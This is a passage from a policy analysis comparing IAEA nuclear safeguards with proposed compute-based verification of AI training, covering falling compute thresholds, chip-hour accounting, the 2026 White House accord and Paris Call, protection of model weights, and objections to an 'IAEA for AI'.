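Unlike the significant quantity for plutonium, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers improve their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after. The 2% remainder, 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, is a quarter of what the model needs today but would be about one and a half times what it needs next year, even if the chips and the accounts stayed the same.

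Anthropic's figures suggest that this is already happening. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss quite capable models, and said that regulators should also look at what models can do.

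backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called this really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models may not include Anthropic's strongest ones, and that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If those still take well over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, chip-hour accounts remain useful for now. To hide a run of 10<sup>27</sup> in a 2% remainder at the example site would take about 40 years.

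It's also becoming less clear which operations to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later training and for having models generate data for other models to learn from. An operator could log such data generation as ordinary inference, although it contributes to training.

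An agency could lower its threshold every year, but then the accounts would have to become more accurate as the number of chips grew. For the example site, a sixfold cut from 10<sup>25</sup> would reduce the acceptable standard error from 0.24% of capacity to 0.04%. That seems unachievable if the realistic error is several per cent. Sensors that detect training would then matter more than the balance, because they do not rely on measuring a small difference between two large totals.

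Another option is to limit what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base shared limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more capable while its measured loss stayed the same.

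Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on a model's loss would keep its meaning as algorithms improve. But inspectors can only test the models they are shown, so they would still have to account for chip-hours to find out whether a company or a state had trained another model in secret.

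## Do the legal powers and institutions behind safeguards exist for AI?

Inspectors need a legal right of access before they can test a company's models or audit its chip-hours. IAEA inspectors have such a right at nuclear facilities because nearly every state has signed a safeguards agreement. No treaty gives anyone a similar right over AI or requires states to declare their chips and training runs. National or European law provides a few of the necessary elements, and companies have voluntarily promised others.

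### What companies and governments promised in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general), signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The accord set no deadlines, but the White House added some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

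The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the arrangement is closer to a financial audit than to an IAEA inspection, where the inspected party does not employ the inspector. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

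The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The text, published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), commits developers to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch text lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while two weeks later President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies on both the Dutch list and the White House one.

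Two other plans are still only proposals. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes its four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.

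The White House deadlines, the Paris text, the British guardrails and Guterres's list all concern models and how companies manage them, and none mentions accounting for chips or compute.

### What safeguards rest on, and what AI has instead

| Foundation of nuclear safeguards | Nearest AI equivalent in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to declare | European notification rules for large models, and companies' own publications | A duty on states that covers chips, internal use and military work |
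| A national accounting authority | Export-control offices and AI safety institutes | An office that keeps a register of chips and checks operators' logs |
| Inspectors' right of access | The European Commission's power to evaluate models, and auditors that companies hire | A right to enter data centres, including at short notice |
| Protection of commercial secrets | Contracts, and chips that can run confidential checks | Rules and equipment that rival states would trust |
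| Independent laboratories and equipment | Government institutes and private evaluators that test models | Secure sensors and computers that the inspected party does not control |
| A board that can find non-compliance | Company board committees, and the European Commission within the EU | An international body with a mandate to judge states |

The European Union has the nearest thing to a duty to declare. Under its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the act excludes AI that serves only military or national security purposes, and mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It also doesn't require a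 balance of chip-hours, so a company could comply without the Commission knowing what most of its chips were doing.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a broader duty. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before giving the developer access. This resembles the IAEA's practice of matching a shipper's report with a receiver's, since two parties would have to give the same account. But several of the largest developers own their data centres, so the developer and the provider may be the same company. The brief also warns that developers could rent chips in another country to get around hardware-based checks.

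For now, most reporting on AI is voluntary. The IAEA also has a voluntary scheme, under which states can report quarterly or monthly instead of once a year and include trade data that their agreements don't require. Krawec compares this scheme with the system cards that AI companies have published since 2019 to describe a new model's abilities and risks. However, the IAEA's voluntary reports supplement a compulsory declaration that inspectors can check, and there is no such declaration for system cards to supplement.

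National authorities have a similar problem. A comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state to set up an accounting system, so a treaty can create the national office it depends on. This lends some support to Britain's decision, reported in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them help from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, but companies could decline both.

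The last row of the table may be the hardest to fill. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board therefore doesn't need proof that the state diverted material, and a state can't escape a finding just by keeping inspectors out. An AI agreement would need this rule even more, because inspectors can't remeasure a past computation. By contrast, under the White House accord, members of the company's own board judge its compliance.

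### How the IAEA protects secrets, and why model weights are harder

INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to other states, although it can give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it. If a plant's drawings are especially sensitive, the state can keep them on its own premises and let inspectors study them there. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can also ask for "managed access", which allows it to cover equipment, for example, as long as inspectors can still resolve the question that prompted their visit.

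A special balance area keeps inspectors out of a room. Suppose a fuel company presses pellets by a secret method. Inspectors measure 500 kg of uranium going in, then 496 kg coming out in pellets and 4 kg in scrap. They don't need to see the press, because pressing can't create or destroy uranium.

The IAEA has had to compromise when the layout of the equipment is secret. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the agency that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. Inspectors could check that the pipework suited low enriched uranium, and operators could limit what inspectors saw of the machines.

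An agency could draw a similar boundary around a server hall and measure the chips, electricity and network traffic that cross it. That would protect the company's secrets well, but computing has no equivalent of the fixed quantity of uranium, so the totals wouldn't show what work the chips had done. The UN advisers accept that a tamper-detecting power meter can authenticate its own readings but can't show what the chips were computing. To learn more, inspectors need evidence from inside the boundary, such as the code, the training data or the model's weights.

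Model weights and code are the most valuable things an AI company has. An inspector who takes a gram of plutonium oxide for analysis can't make a bomb from it, but one who copies the weights has the complete model. The company might never notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. Code is worse in one way, because an inspector could remember a useful idea without copying anything. Penalties for breaking confidentiality can't undo either kind of leak.

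It is better if inspectors never hold the secret. With confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, both sides review a program and each supplies an input that the other cannot see. The developer might supply the model and the inspectors a set of test questions, and both would learn only the score. The UN advisers caution that this is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could try.

Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns can be overcome if researchers first develop secure inspection methods. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But Baker wrote in 2023, before two states bombed Iran's declared sites, and a government might now be less willing to tell inspectors where its most important data centre is. Harack and colleagues call the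 conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

### The case for an "IAEA for AI" and its limits

People mean different things by an "IAEA for AI". In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage says the agency would need access and credibility. Access would let it inspect the largest data centres, check that chips and weights weren't disappearing, and audit models against safety standards. Credibility would mean that nearly everyone trusted it to know the subject and stick to the facts.

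Brundage supports the idea and thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, while there are nine nuclear powers. The UN advisers make a related argument for verification through compute, but they don't propose an agency modelled on the IAEA. They stress the scale of the hardware and the fact that suppliers can withhold chips, unlike algorithms. They put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%.

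Baker reports that the strongest widely used verification system in each of three fields (non-proliferation, US and Soviet or Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans) had no known major failure. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because those systems had faced only a few known attempts at a serious violation.

Krawec notes that many people dismiss the IAEA analogy as unworkable for a formal AI regulator, and cites Horowitz (2024) as an example. Such critics tend to point to differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Krawec avoids that argument by considering each safeguards tool separately, but inventories and inspections need the power to compel a reply, which this approach can't provide.

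Brundage, who is sometimes listed among the critics, argues that such an agency would be useful but insufficient. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. There is also a "last mile" problem, because inspectors can't measure a state's decision to build a weapon the way they measure uranium. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. Brundage expects that an agency for AI could track the ten largest data centres but would find the top thousand much harder. It might also struggle to detect that a company had quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research.

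### Testing four objections

**Private companies hold the technology.** As a legal objection, this is the weakest of the four. Private companies also run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects them because the state has signed an agreement and passed laws that bind its operators. The AI Act shows that laws can impose duties on AI developers too. The practical problem is whether governments are able and willing to impose them. Guterres argues that power is moving from states to a few companies, and said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Most governments would therefore have to build their national authority almost from nothing, though only a few host the largest developers.

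**The leading AI states would have to accept inspection.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five nuclear-armed states choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. An AI treaty that gave the United States and China the same exemption would leave out most of the activity it was meant to cover. The treaties limiting Washington's and Moscow's own weapons are a better precedent. Under several of them, each side declared its weapons and the other sent inspectors to check. Those inspections depended on relations between the two governments, and Russia suspended the last of these treaties, New START, in 2023. Even so, the exemption seems to be a reason not to copy the non-proliferation bargain, rather than a reason to give up on inspecting powerful states.

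**It isn't clear what states would get in return.** Countries that accepted nuclear safeguards could buy reactors and fuel. For AI, Macron has suggested making agreement with the Paris principles a condition of market access, and participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips. The UN advisers' scheme would give large amounts of compute only to certified developers from participating countries.

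Such offers could attract a country with few chips, but the United States and China have little need of them. Those two could instead gain reassurance about each other. Brundage calls this breathing room, because no developer would have to abandon caution for fear that a rival already had. Whether that reassurance is worth an inspection depends on how dangerous a government believes AI to be. Baker thought in 2023 that states gave AI security too low a priority to accept burdensome checks, though heads of government have since begun to talk about it very differently.

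**AI changes faster than a treaty body can.** INFCIRC/153 offers a partial solution because it requires the timely detection of significant quantities without defining them. The IAEA could therefore set or revise the figures without renegotiating every agreement. An AI treaty could similarly leave its compute threshold to a technical committee.

New powers take longer to establish. The IAEA's post-Iraq reform took four years to produce the model Additional Protocol. If AI methods kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 1,300-fold in four years. A treaty would therefore have to grant broad powers at the start, when states trust the agency least.

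The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that governments had time to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some AI activities could be hours or less, though the most dangerous ones might still take months. Inspection would work much better if the period were months, but nobody yet knows which is typical.

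### Building on what exists

Work could start with Krawec's public database, which needs no legal powers. The IAEA's version collects news, trade reports, scientific papers and social media posts, refreshes twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts typically spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries for the countries they cover. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments, and give a future inspectorate some idea of where to look for undeclared sites.

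The accords might also grow. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, as IAEA safeguards did when they spread from research reactors to a country's entire nuclear industry. If the US government accredited the White House accord's auditors and had them check compute logs, the auditors could begin to do the work of a national accounting authority. The Paris signatories have agreed to publish evaluation results in a comparable form and to support cooperation between testing institutes, which could lead to shared laboratories. Neither accord contains anything that could become an international board.

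What happens in the next few months depends a good deal on people who have not yet committed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year target. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on this but needs the support of the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.
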